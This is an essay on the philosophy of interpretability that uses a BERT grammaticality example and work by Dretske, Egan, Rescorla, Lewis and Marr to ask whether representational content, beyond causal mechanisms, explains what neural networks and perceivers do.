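# Causal Mechanisms and Representational Content in Explanations of Neural Networks

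## What would it mean to explain a network by its causes or by what it represents?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training process adjusts until the network performs some task well. Its builders can usually show that it performs well without being able to explain how. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to explain a network's output either by the internal states that caused it or by what those states represent, for example that a word is a noun or that a picture contains fur. Philosophers have argued for decades about how these two kinds of explanation are related in the case of human and animal minds, and the same argument now arises for networks.

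In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) imagines researchers training BERT to predict whether sentences are grammatical. BERT is a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, partly by predicting hidden words. The researchers train it further on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, which Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) introduced in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*. The corpus contains 10,657 English sentences from the linguistics literature, each labelled "grammatical" or "ungrammatical". Suppose BERT mislabels one of its grammatical sentences, "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher proposes that the model made the error because it judged "waltzes" to be a verb, when it is a noun.

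"Waltzes" can be a verb, as in "she waltzes well", and a reader who took it for one here would find two verbs with the same subject and reject the sentence. Harding does not claim that BERT makes this error, or that this would be the reason if it did. She treats the case as a toy example and expects any true explanation to be much more complicated. She argues that nobody can check the proposal without first working out what it means for a network to represent a word as a verb, and to be wrong about it.

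A second researcher could explain the same output without mentioning verbs. BERT splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called its activations, by using the weights to combine the activations from the layer below. In Harding's set-up, a simple classifier then turns the final layer's activations at the first position into two probabilities, one for each label. For this sentence, "ungrammatical" received the higher probability because of the values of those final activations. Those values resulted from the activations one layer down, and so on back to the input, and anyone who has the weights can check the arithmetic at every step.

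That account is complete in one sense, but Millière and Buckner argue in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that such an account would be useless as an explanation. They point out that a researcher could in principle write out an entire language model as one giant mathematical function and still be unable to explain why it behaves as it does in a specific context. In the "waltzes" example, the network's output was wrong even though it multiplied and added correctly at every step, so the mistake can't be found in the arithmetic. A list of numbers also gives little idea of which other sentences will cause trouble. The first researcher's explanation does identify a mistake, and it implies that BERT should cope with "John danced minuets across the room", since "minuets" is hardly ever a verb.

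But the first researcher has left out everything that the second one has, including which layer holds the judgement about "waltzes" and how that judgement reaches the classifier. The first explanation might also fit the output perfectly and still be false, because one wrong label can't distinguish it from an alternative. Perhaps "danced" seldom takes a direct object in BERT's training text, and the network rejects the sentence for that reason, without using parts of speech.

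### Vehicle and content

Philosophers of cognitive science distinguish a representation's vehicle, the physical or numerical state that does the representing, from its content, which is what the state represents. On a map, a printed blue line is a vehicle and the course of a river is its content. In BERT, the vehicle would be a pattern of activations, and the content, on the first researcher's account, would be that "waltzes" is a verb. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, the philosopher Frances Egan holds that a state has content if and only if it represents things as being a certain way, so that there is a condition under which it is accurate. In the BERT example that condition is not met, so the representation is inaccurate.

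Egan illustrates the distinction with a machine that adds. Two physical states of the machine cause a third. Under a suitable interpretation, the first two stand for the numbers 2 and 3, and the third stands for 5. All the causation is between the physical states, but someone who knew only about those states would not know that the machine was adding.

Interpretability researchers often blur this distinction by using "feature" for both sides of it. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an introduction for those researchers, collects examples from two well-known interpretability papers. In some passages a feature is something inside the network, such as a curve detector or a direction in the space of possible activations, while in others it is something in the picture, such as a dog's snout. Using the word both ways confuses two lines of research, one into what an image classifier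 represents (dogs, or merely fluffy things?) and the other into which parts of the network do the representing.

The word "representation" is also ambiguous. In machine learning it often means any intermediate activation. In that sense BERT has a representation of "waltzes" at every layer, and none of them could be wrong, because they are just the numbers that the network computed. The first researcher needs a stronger sense, in which a representation can be wrong and helps explain the system's success, because the system would have failed at the task if it had not represented the property. Being wrong in this sense is different from lacking information. A network whose activations carry no information about parts of speech does not misrepresent "waltzes" as a verb, just as a thermometer does not misrepresent the humidity.

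Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, suspect that engineers call activations "representations" because they assume that activations represent things in the stronger sense. That assumption may be right, but someone has to show that it is. Harding finds it compelling that current models have internal representations of linguistic properties, but she leaves room for the opposite view. On that view, all that happens inside a network is the movement of points around a high-dimensional space, and talk of nouns and verbs is a misleading summary of the network's outward behavior.

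### Causes and mechanisms

Even the second researcher needs philosophy, because a list of everything that happened before an output doesn't yet explain it. Most of what happened may have made no difference. The philosopher James Woodward developed the most widely used account of what it means to make a difference. On this account, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is a change to C that affects E, if at all, only through C. A causal explanation therefore has to let us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

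The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives a familiar example of an explanation that fails this test. A man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills don't explain why, since he would not have become pregnant without them either. An activation inside BERT could be similarly irrelevant to the model's output. It might take one value for every verb and another for every noun, but the output might stay exactly the same when a researcher changes that value.

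Woodward's definition also shows why changing the input sentence is a poor substitute for intervening inside the network. If BERT accepts "minuets" where it rejected "waltzes", the cause may be the word's part of speech, its rarity, or the number of tokens BERT splits it into, since the swap changes all three.

On Woodward's account, an explanation is better the more what-if questions it answers. The philosophers Franklin-Hall and Weslake object that the most detailed explanation would then always be the best. A full record of BERT's activations would be a better explanation than "it took the word for a verb", however illuminating that description is. The case of smoking suggests that detail is not always an advantage. Cigarette smoke contains several carcinogens, and any one of them makes a difference to only some cases of lung cancer, whereas smoking makes a difference to most of them.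 By the same reasoning, if many different patterns of activation all lead BERT to process a word as a verb, then "it took the word for a verb" could identify what the output depended on better than a description of any one pattern. The analogy only works if those patterns have a common effect on the rest of the network, which would have to be tested by experiment.

We can also know a cause without knowing the mechanism. A randomised trial can establish that a drug produces recovery without showing how. Describing the mechanism means describing the parts of the system, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the result. For a nerve impulse, these include the cell membrane, the ion channels in it, and the order in which the channels open and close. For BERT, they would include the components that determine whether "waltzes" is a noun or a verb, the later components that respond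 to the result, and the route from those components to the classifier.

"Mechanistic interpretability", now an influential branch of the field, takes its name from mechanisms. Williams and colleagues observe that its researchers mostly assume that the basic parts of a network's mechanisms are features, and that explaining a network by its features is a way of explaining it by its representations. If they are right, the two researchers in Harding's example may not be rivals, because one has proposed a part for the mechanism that could be looked for in the other's record of activity.

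Most of the evidence comes from three techniques. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's activations. An ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, an average or its value on another input, while the rest of the network runs as usual. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another, for example from a sentence that BERT accepts into the sentence about waltzes.

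### Three separate questions

People who argue about whether content explains anything are often arguing about different questions.

One question is whether content is a cause. The adding machine suggests that it is not, and Egan holds that a representation affects a process only through its vehicle. BERT's classifier would respond in the same way to the same numbers whatever they meant. Some philosophers, including Fred Dretske, have nevertheless looked for a causal role for content.

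Someone who denies that content causes anything can still think that citing it improves an explanation. Egan thinks that a full theory of the computation, together with the facts about how internal states vary with things outside, is enough to explain when a system succeeds and when it fails. But she thinks content is still useful as a "gloss" on that theory, because it connects the mathematics to the ability people wanted to understand and helps them keep track of what is going on. The best gloss depends on their purposes. For example, a biologist interested in a frog's place in its habitat will probably describe the state that triggers a flick of its tongue as representing a fly, while one interested in how the frog's visual system works may prefer "small dark moving thing".

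Harding gives content a larger role than Egan does. She holds that complex linguistic tasks have no clear explanation without representation. She and Egan could therefore both accept the first researcher's remark about "waltzes" and still disagree about what would be lost by deleting the word "verb" from it. Egan would say we lose a convenience, at least once the theory of the computation was complete, while Harding would say we lose the only explanation anyone could follow.

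Neither of these questions settles which experiments give evidence of content. If a probe can predict "verb" from an activation, the information is there, but BERT may not use it. If ablating the activation changes the output, BERT uses the activation, but possibly for other information it carries, such as how common the word is. Harding's standard requires that the activations carry the information, that the network use it, and that the activations be able to misrepresent the property. In the example, this means that altering the activation to mark "waltzes" as a noun, while changing as little else as possible, should make BERT assign a higher probability to "grammatical".

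It is easy to confuse the question of what caused an output with the question of what the network represented. Suppose a researcher patches an activation, sees the label change, and concludes that the network's mistake about the verb caused the output. The experiment supports the claim that the activation, as the vehicle that may carry content, affected the label. The researcher needs further evidence to show that the activation had the content "verb", and a philosophical argument, which patching cannot supply, to show that this content did any of the causing.

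Neural networks are a good place to separate these questions. Neuroscientists can switch some neurons on or off with light, or remove a gene they suspect is important, but they cannot record everything that happens in a brain or run the same moment twice. Anyone who has a network's weights can record every activation, set any of them to any value, and rerun the same input with everything else unchanged. Millière and Buckner stress that networks remain opaque despite this access, so missing measurements cannot explain why they are hard to understand. Harding's example also avoids a dispute among philosophers about whether a system that learns from text alone can represent the world beyond the text. A word's part of speech is a fact about the sentence, so researchers can ask whether BERT represents "waltzes" as a noun without first deciding whether it can represent dancing.

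## Can what a state means make a difference to what it causes?

Even if a state in BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb and pushes the output towards "ungrammatical", the output may not depend on what the state means. Fred Dretske's example was a soprano who shatters a glass by singing a plea on a high note. The meaning of her words is irrelevant to the effect, as he pointed out in a 1988 passage quoted in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*. Nonsense at the same pitch and volume would also have broken the glass. Dretske feared that the same might be true of thoughts. In a passage quoted in *It Is What You Think*, he says that their being beliefs and desires would then be as irrelevant to what we do as a brick's having been made in Hoboken is to its breaking a window.

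The meaning of a soprano's words plays no part in shattering a glass, but it is hard to accept that the meaning of our own thoughts plays no part in what we do. The philosopher Michael Rescorla, interviewed in 3:16's *Bayesian Models*, gives the example of walking to the sink because he wants a drink of water. The fact that his desire is for water seems to help explain why he walks to where the water is.

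### Why content looks idle

The worry grew out of an attempt to make thought scientifically respectable. In the 1960s several philosophers and cognitive scientists proposed that the mind is something like a Turing machine, an idealised computer that writes and erases symbols according to fixed rules. Jerry Fodor, who developed the best-known version, wanted to explain why the causal relations between thoughts parallel the relations between their contents. For example, someone who believes that it is raining and that it is Tuesday will usually also believe that it is raining. A machine can reproduce this parallel without understanding anything. If it follows the rule "when you find a string of the form *P and Q*, write down *P*", it only has to detect the shape of the word "and", yet the rule will never lead from a truth to a falsehood.

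Fodor's "formality condition" extends this to all mental processes. It holds that they depend only on a representation's form, or syntax, and not on its semantic properties, such as whether it is true or what it refers to. He meant this as a defence of content, because it showed how a physical system could operate in line with what its representations mean. But it also implies that the system never responds to the meanings themselves.

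If a state's form settled its content, a difference in content would always bring a difference in form. *How Does Mind Matter?* reports that most philosophers reject this and think content depends partly on factors outside the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph is of Judy because she played the right part in producing it, which no inspection of the print would reveal. Hilary Putnam's famous "Twin Earth" case applies the idea to thoughts. He imagined a planet just like ours except that the liquid its people call "water" is a different compound, XYZ. A man there thinks about XYZ when his double on Earth thinks about water, but they behave the same way, for example by walking to the sink.

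Stephen Stich concluded in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983) that cognitive science should do without content. His "syntactic theory of the mind" matches each cognitive state to a formula so that the states' causes and effects follow the formal relations between the formulas, without specifying what the formulas mean. Stich argued that an exact physical replica of a person would react to everything as the original would, so psychology should ignore any difference between them, including differences in their histories. He knew that some descriptions would still fit only one of them. For example, the original can sell his car, while the replica, who doesn't own one, can only make the same movements. Stich thought that such descriptions mixed psychology with other matters, in this case the law of property.

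Stich also thought that content was too imprecise for a psychological theory. He described Mrs T, who had lost much of her memory in old age. She would say that President McKinley had been assassinated, but she couldn't say whether he was dead. There seems to be no good answer to whether she believed that he had been assassinated. We could state a theory that recorded only which mental formulas she had left, and how they interacted, without settling this question.

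Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument rests on the premise that every physical event has a complete physical cause, and it would apply even if the mind were nothing like a computer. When a desire for water sends someone to the sink, the movement of the legs is a physical event, so something physical, presumably the firing of neurons, is enough to bring it about. *Content and causation* sets out the remaining options. The psychological state may have no physical effects, or it may be identical with something physical. Otherwise the movement has two sufficient causes every time, like the death of a man hit by two bullets at once. Kim aimed the argument at philosophers who held that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical with them. He thought they would have to either give up that position or conclude that thoughts do nothing, a conclusion he did not want to draw himself.

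For someone studying a neural network, this argument rules out too much. Activations are numbers that a chip realises in voltages. If a complete physical cause leaves nothing for content to cause, it seems to leave nothing for activations or Fodor's syntax to cause either. Kim could reply that we can identify an activation with whatever the chip is doing at that moment. Content is harder to identify with anything in the chip, but only because it depends on history and surroundings, and that dependence was the original problem.

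### Dretske's two kinds of cause

Dretske did not accept that what a state means makes no difference to what it causes. If beliefs and desires were not causally relevant to behaviour, he wrote, "I, for one, fail to see why it would be worth having them". His solution was to change what we are trying to explain.

A thermostat turns on the heating when the room gets cold. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, the event that sets the process off. It turns on the heating rather than the washing machine because an electrician wired the thermostat to the heating. The electrician's work is a structuring cause, one that explains why this trigger has this effect. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (Dretske, 2004) gives the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.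 *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, by Kevin Mitchell in The Transmitter, makes a similar distinction between "production causes", physical events that drive other physical events, and "dependence causes", the states of a system that explain why some neural activity has the effect it does.

Dretske held that explaining what someone does by their reasons always means looking for a structuring cause. When a duke stands up because the queen has come in, her entrance is the triggering cause. His reasons explain why his internal representation of her entrance makes him stand rather than having some other effect. On this view, content can help explain behavior even if neurons do all the triggering.

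*Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) describes how learning can make a state's content relevant to what the state causes. An internal state *indicates* that something is so if, given the background conditions, the state occurs only when it is so. Indication isn't yet representation, because it can't be false. Suppose a rat has a state that indicates the presence of a bar, and pressing the bar brings food. Through learning, the state comes to cause pressing because it indicated a bar. The state thereby acquires the function of indicating a bar, and it becomes a representation because it can now fail in that function.

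Training a neural network looks rather like this. If a pattern of activations tended to occur with verbs, and using it helped the network predict hidden words, then training would have strengthened the pattern's influence on later layers. In Dretske's terms, the connection between the pattern and verbs would be a structuring cause of the network's behaviour.

Ludwig thinks that Dretske's account fails. He begins with the intuition that if you became convinced a man had existed for only five minutes, you would still explain his actions by his reasons, although he had almost no learning history. He puts more weight on the fact that a belief has no fixed effect. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may do nothing, hit you, or plan your downfall, depending on what else I believe and want. A history that explains why a state came to cause one movement can't explain why it now causes a different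 one. Dretske could answer that learning recruits the state for a flexible role, but Ludwig doubts that reinforcement could do this, because it is sensitive only to stimulation at the body's surface and not to the distant things the belief is about.

I don't think this second objection applies well to networks. Training adjusts many connections at once, across many contexts, so it can shape a role as easily as a single response. And when the property is a word's part of speech, it belongs to the sentence the network receives, so there is no distant object that the network could fail to track.

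Ludwig's last objection is harder to answer. On Dretske's account, a state gets its content by being recruited to cause a movement, so it already causes the movement by the time it has any content. Its content therefore can't explain why it came to cause the movement. The earlier fact that the state used to indicate a bar explains this. A defender can say that citing the content is a way of pointing to that earlier fact, but Ludwig asks why we shouldn't then cite the fact directly.

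Other critics argue that learning doesn't even require indication. Whether a state indicates a bar depends on what would happen in general, whereas learning can only respond to what actually happened. If the state and the bar had occurred together by luck every time during training, the rat would have developed the same wiring. The structuring cause would therefore be a run of co-occurrences, not information or meaning. The same applies to a neural network, because training can shape it only through the examples in the training data.

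This supports only part of what Dretske wanted to show. The relation between a state and the world helps explain how the system came to be as it is, but the relation is not yet content at that stage, and it does not cause what the system does now. When BERT rejects a sentence, its training can explain why it was disposed to do so, but that sentence and the activations at the time triggered the rejection.

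### Program explanation

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit made a weaker claim, that content can be relevant to what happens even if it causes nothing itself. In their best-known example, the water in a sealed glass flask boils and the flask cracks. A particular molecule, not the temperature, breaks a bond in the glass by striking it at a particular spot. But the boiling still explains the cracking well, because at that temperature some molecule or other is almost bound to hit the glass hard enough. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the cracking, meaning that it more or less guarantees that some lower-level property will cause it.

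This kind of explanation also shows that the flask would have cracked even if that particular molecule had missed. The molecule's full path shows only what happened this time. An explanation by content might have the same advantage, much as smoking explains more cases of lung cancer than any single carcinogen does.

It is hard to say which properties program for an effect and which merely accompany it. One proposed test is whether the effect would have been the same however the property was realised, but properties that include irrelevant details can pass it. Being a flask of boiling water that belongs to Mr Smith is one such property. Any flask with this property would crack however its molecules moved, but Mr Smith's ownership has nothing to do with the cracking.

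Twin Earth suggests that part of a state's content may make no difference to what the state causes. A desire for water programs for a walk to the sink, but so does a desire for XYZ, the substance that takes water's place on Twin Earth. Both desires arise from thirst and lead to drinking, and this shared role could explain the walk whether the desire is about water or XYZ. So program explanation gives a good account of how a pattern's role in a network could explain an output across many different sets of numbers. It doesn't show that the role's connection with things outside the network adds anything to the explanation.

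### Changing what a state means

*The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation* (Rescorla, 2012) challenges the idea that computation is sensitive to syntax but not to semantics. Rescorla told 3:16 that this idea is an "ungrounded philosophical dogma", and that anyone who accepts it has already almost conceded that content makes no causal difference. He tests the idea by asking Woodward's question of whether intervening on content would change the outcome.

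The result depends on where the content comes from. Some systems have only derived content, which observers assign to them. If an accountant decides that a spreadsheet column stands for euros instead of dollars, the column's meaning changes but the sums stay the same, so meaning is irrelevant to the computation. Other systems help to generate their own content, with help from evolution and their causal interactions with the world. Rescorla thinks people are like this. If somebody manipulates him into wanting orange juice instead of water, his underlying mental representation changes too, and he behaves differently. So at least some interventions on content change behaviour, which is enough to satisfy Woodward's definition.

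Rescorla says ordinary digital computers have derived content, and he leaves open the case of a really sophisticated robot. A trained network is hard to classify. It runs on a digital computer, and researchers can relabel an activation without changing what the network does. But if a pattern came to carry information about verbs through training, and later layers use that information, it is hard to see the content as simply assigned by an observer.

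Woodward requires that changing the desire affect the outcome only through the desire's content. But replacing a desire for water with a desire for juice also replaces one brain state with another, and a sceptic will say that the new brain state, not its content, sends the person to the fridge. To convince the sceptic, we would have to change the content while holding fixed its vehicle, the brain state that carries it.

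Defenders of higher-level causes reply that nobody makes this demand elsewhere. You can't change the temperature of a gas without changing how its molecules move, yet heating a sealed container raises the pressure. Where one property depends on another in this way, an experiment has to let them change together. I find this convincing about temperature, but the temperature of a gas depends only on the gas itself, whereas content seems to depend partly on things outside the vehicle. We can therefore change those things without changing the vehicle, at least in imagination, as in the Twin Earth case, where the content changes but the legs move in the same way.

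Two networks could have identical weights, one because it was trained on English text and the other by chance, from a random number generator. On Dretske's theory, only the first represents anything. But both would give the same output for every possible sentence. If content depends on history, this difference in content doesn't affect any output.

Outcomes described by their relation to the world are a partial exception. The man on Earth comes back from the sink with water and his double comes back with XYZ, so in that sense they did different things. But a sceptic can explain the difference by what is in the taps, without mentioning either man's thoughts.

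Rescorla also replies that the sceptic has no right to assume a vehicle that stays the same while its content changes. He thinks that many mental representations are "semantically permeated", meaning that what they represent (water, for example) is part of what makes them the representations they are. This may well suit the psychology of perception, which often has no other way of identifying the states it studies. It is less persuasive for networks, because researchers can always identify an activation by its numbers alone. If those numbers stayed the same, everything computed from them would too.

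Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, take a different route. They accept that computation is insensitive to content, but deny that this makes content causally irrelevant. Their starting point is that one physical state can realise several different computations. Imagine a component with two inputs, each of which can be low, medium or high. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium in every other case. If we count medium and high as "1", the component computes OR, because its output is 1 whenever at least one input is. If we count only high as "1", the same component computes AND. Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, argues that content determines which function a system computes. If so, content has a say in which computation is there to do any causing. (Geiger, Harding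 and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose a dependence in the other direction, with content depending on the algorithm that a system implements.)

But the component's output stays at medium whichever way we count it. The argument therefore helps only if computations are themselves causes, in addition to the physical states that realise them, and Harbecke and Shagrir take no position on how the two levels of causation are connected.

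### Is content part of a mechanism?

If content is relevant at all, it matters what kind of explanation it can belong to. Campbell, in *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology*, considers whether studying psychological causes has to mean studying mechanisms. Rescorla is sure that it doesn't. Visual scientists explain several motion illusions by supposing that the visual system assigns a high prior probability to objects moving slowly. When experimenters manipulate that prior, people see the same stimuli as moving faster. The model identifies a cause of what people see without describing any neural machinery.

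Rescorla thinks this is a problem for philosophers who make mechanisms the core of explanation. He compares the visual model to the ideal gas law, which explains a gas's pressure by its temperature, volume and amount without mentioning molecules. He argues that mechanistic detail can even hinder explanation. For example, describing the gears in the presses that print banknotes does not improve an explanation of inflation.

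Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, reply that he has misread his opponents. Mechanists such as Craver accept Woodward's account of causes and never required every explanation to describe a mechanism. They distinguish etiological explanations, which cite what led up to something, from constitutive ones, which show how its parts produce it. Suppose Anna warms a balloon with a hair dryer and it pops. The gas law helps explain why it popped. But if someone asks why gases expand when heated, the law only restates the fact in mathematical form. This is like saying a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to put people to sleep.

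The model of vision can likewise explain why someone saw a particular speed on a particular occasion, but not why the visual system behaves as the model describes. To explain that, we need to know how the brain stores its expectations, perhaps in the tuning of cells in the sensory cortex. Siegel and Craver add that a constitutive explanation needs only some detail about the mechanism, and that more detail doesn't automatically improve it.

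I think they are right about this, but their reply doesn't settle whether content makes a causal difference. Both sides agree that changing the prior changes what people see. An experiment that changes the prior also changes how the brain encodes it, so the sceptic can still attribute the effect to the encoding.

Kohár argues in *Neural Machines* that content can't enter constitutive explanations on any viable theory of content. To belong to a phenomenon's mechanism, a property has to be located where the phenomenon happens, and the two have to depend on each other. On theories that take a state's content to be whatever it indicates, content rests on conditional probabilities, such as how likely a word is to be a verb given a certain pattern of activations. Such a probability is not located inside the network while it processes a single sentence. On theories that compare representations to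 maps, content rests on a resemblance between a group of neurons and part of the environment. That content and the phenomenon can depend on each other, but the content isn't located where the phenomenon happens, because the resemblance is with something outside. Kohár allows an exception when part of the brain models another part of the brain or body, since both ends of the relation can then lie inside the organism.

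This conclusion leaves the vehicle in the mechanism, so a full account of how BERT gets from "John danced waltzes across the room" to a label could still include the pattern of activations that supposedly marks a verb. It also doesn't apply to etiological explanations, such as a history of how training gave BERT that pattern. Kohár presents the argument as a defence of non-representationalism, the view that explanations in cognitive neuroscience don't need representations, but one can accept that content is not part of the mechanism and still use it for other purposes. Egan can do so easily, because on her view in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, states have meaning only relative to a gloss.

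## Does explaining perception require content?

Perception is a good test of Egan's view that content belongs only to a gloss. Scientists have worked out some perceptual processes in mathematical detail. But we also want to know whether a perceiver got things right, and we can't learn that from a list of causes and effects. Philosophers were asking how causation and accuracy are related in vision long before David Marr and others produced computational theories of it.

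### Seeing takes more than a match

Suppose it looks to you as if there is a clock on the shelf, and there is one. Grice (1961), in *The Causal Theory of Perception*, pointed out that you may still not be seeing it. An expert might be stimulating your cortex so that you would have the same impression even if the shelf were empty. In Grice's less fanciful example, a pillar stands exactly where there seems to be one, but a mirror hides it from you and reflects a similar pillar that stands elsewhere. Your impression fits the hidden pillar, yet you see the reflected one. Grice thought you don't see the hidden pillar because it has no effect on how things look to you.

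According to the causal theory of perception, we see an object only if it helps to cause our experience. This condition isn't sufficient, because the sun and our own eyes also help to cause it. The philosopher H. H. Price had suggested excluding them on the grounds that a change in the sun would affect all our visual impressions, whereas a change in the object we see affects only some of them. Grice replied with the example of several objects on a dark night, each lit by its own hidden torch. If someone tampers with one torch, only one object looks different, but we don't see the torch. He concluded that the object has to cause the experience in the right kind of way, and that our everyday concept of seeing leaves the details as "a blank space to be filled in by the specialist".

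Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, argued that whether someone sees doesn't depend on the kind of process that causes their experience. He imagined a blind man with a light meter on his head and electrodes in his brain. Whenever the scene in front of him is bright enough, the electrodes give him an experience of one particular landscape. One day that landscape happens to be in front of him, in good light. The scene causes an experience that matches it, but the man doesn't see. Lewis thought that someone with a prosthetic eye, made from a television camera, a computer and electrodes, would see, so the artificial process isn't what stops the man from seeing. Even if a loose wire let the prosthetic eye work only once, its owner would see on that occasion.

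The man with the light meter doesn't see, because any other scene of the same brightness would have given him the same experience. For Lewis, someone sees if the scene causes an experience that matches it, and if each of a large range of alternative scenes would have caused an experience that closely matched it, with many of these experiences differing from one another. Meeting this condition is a matter of degree, so there can be borderline cases of seeing.

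Lewis admitted that his account gives a surprising answer in one case. A person's eyes work normally, but a censor is ready to make sure they have one particular experience whatever is in front of them. The scene happens to produce that experience anyway, so the censor does nothing. Lewis said that this person doesn't see, because they can't tell one scene from another.

He also described a case in which a man's experiences correlate perfectly with what is in front of him, but he doesn't see it. The man hallucinates at random while a computer monitors his brain, predicts each hallucination and lights up a screen in front of him to match. Anyone with a record of both could work out the display from the experiences or the experiences from the display, but the screen doesn't cause the experiences; earlier states of his brain cause both.

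Lewis's test is about causes, but he couldn't have stated it without content. He said that an experience matches a scene to the extent that its content is correct, and that its content is roughly that of the belief it tends to produce. Dependence alone isn't enough for a match. In another of his examples, he has to do business with Martians but can't stand the sight of them, so a hypnotist makes every Martian look to him like a nice black cat. His experience depends reliably on the Martian, but it is wrong about what is there. Grice had made a similar point about distorting spectacles, which let us see objects that we may not be able to recognise. The causal facts can therefore determine which object someone sees without determining whether they see it accurately.

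### Do experiences have content at all?

Lewis assumed that visual experiences have content. On this view, often called representationalism, an experience might represent that there is a white cup on the table, and the experience is accurate if there is one. Someone who hallucinates a cup can have an experience with the same content, which would explain why the two experiences seem alike to the people who have them.

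Naive realists deny that ordinary seeing consists in representing anything. Niikawa defines naive realism as the view that the subject's seeing an object in the environment with its visible properties constitutes what an accurate visual experience is like. On this view, when someone sees a cup, the cup itself is part of the experience, so no inner state needs to describe it. This fits the natural thought that sight puts us in direct contact with things.

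Hallucination is the obvious difficulty, since there is no cup to see. Philosophers have traditionally argued that if a hallucination could be indistinguishable from seeing, the two must be experiences of the same kind. According to a review of a collection on hallucination in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, disjunctivists reject that inference and hold that seeing a cup and hallucinating one can be different kinds of experience even if the subject can't tell them apart. When a straight stick looks bent in water, a naive realist can say that we see the stick itself and that only our judgement about it is mistaken.

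Representationalists and naive realists disagree about conscious experience. A naive realist could be right about what it is to see a cup and still accept that unconscious states inside the visual system represent edges or shapes. Egan belongs to neither camp. She holds that to have an experience of red is to have the kind of experience that people typically have in front of something red. Orlandi (2026) points out in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* that this view is compatible with both representationalism and naive realism, because it leaves open what that typical experience consists in. Evidence about states inside the visual system has to come from theories of how vision works.

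### Marr's edge detector

Marr's theory in *Vision* (1982) is about how the brain gets from a pattern of light on the retina to knowledge of what is where. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, discusses one of the earliest steps, a filter whose input is the light intensity at each point in the image. The filter first smooths the image, replacing each value with a weighted average of the values around it, so that stray specks have less effect. The weights follow a bell-shaped curve called a Gaussian. The filter then applies an operation called the Laplacian, which measures how sharply the rate of change in intensity is changing.

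A row of six points with intensities of 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50 shows why this is useful. The steps between neighbouring points are 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0, and the differences between those steps are 0, 40, −40 and 0. The switch from positive to negative, called a zero-crossing, occurs where the image suddenly gets brighter. Smoothing would spread the change over more points without removing the switch. Marr wrote the filter as ∇²G ∗ I, where I is the image, G is the Gaussian, ∇² is the Laplacian, and the star means that the filter operates at every point.

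A zero-crossing marks a sudden change in the image, which might come from the edge of a table, a shadow or a change of paint. Marr therefore supposed that the visual system uses several filters with different amounts of smoothing. If all the filters detect a sharp change in the same place, something physical is usually there, such as the boundary of an object.

The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in 1986 that Marr's theory classifies visual states partly by their distal content, meaning what they represent in the perceiver's surroundings and not just in the image. Egan (1992), in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, sets out the case for Burge's reading before arguing against it. Marr often describes a state by the thing that normally causes it. His theory also relies on assumptions about the world. Shimon Ullman, for example, had proved that if four points on a rigid object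 don't all lie in one plane, three views are enough to work out their arrangement in space. A visual system that treats moving points as parts of a rigid body will usually be right, but only because most things around us are rigid. It may therefore seem impossible to say what the mechanism is without mentioning the environment.

Egan replies that the visual system contains this assumption only in the sense that it works well where the assumption is true. The same mechanism could exist in a world where nothing was rigid, though it would be of little use. She also points out that Marr accepted the formula for the filter as "a precise specification of what the retina does", at least from a computational point of view. He warned that the items he called "edges" and "bars" at this stage did not individually correspond to anything physical.

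This is good evidence about the early stages of Marr's theory, but weaker evidence about the later stages, which are supposed to recover the three-dimensional shapes of objects. Egan accepts that scientists can sensibly interpret those later states as being about the world, but she denies that the interpretation is part of the theory.

### Theory and gloss

Egan has defended this position in several papers and in her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, reconstructs much of her argument as a series of premises. With her claim about the environment added, it goes roughly like this:

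1. Content helps to explain perception only if it belongs to the "theory proper", meaning the part of a theory that is enough to explain the ability in question.
2. To belong there, content would have to be part of what makes a state the kind of state it is, and a natural relation between the state and the world would have to determine it.
3. Computational theories instead identify states by the mathematical function that the system computes.
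4. General facts about the environment explain why computing that function leads to success.
5. No natural relation picks out a single content, so scientists choose one partly to suit their purposes.

The conclusion is that content belongs to the gloss, which connects a formula such as ∇²G ∗ I with the ability to see.

Egan supports the third premise with an example from the philosopher Martin Davies, who had used it to argue for the opposite conclusion. Suppose one component of a creature's visual system is physically identical to a component of its auditory system. The visual component helps work out the shapes of surfaces, and the auditory component helps work out some property of sounds. If a surgeon swapped them, the creature would see and hear exactly as before. Egan concludes that the two components are the same computational mechanism, although we would describe one as representing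 surfaces and the other as representing sounds.

Orlandi thinks that this begs the question. The two components might perform the same calculation, but the two sides disagree about whether their states are of the same kind. An aneroid barometer, for instance, can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and where. Egan could answer that it works as an altimeter because air pressure falls with height and the pilot acts on the reading. Those are facts about the environment and about use, and her theory proper can include both. Neither the swap nor the barometer settles the matter, because both sides agree about everything that would happen and disagree only about how to classify it.

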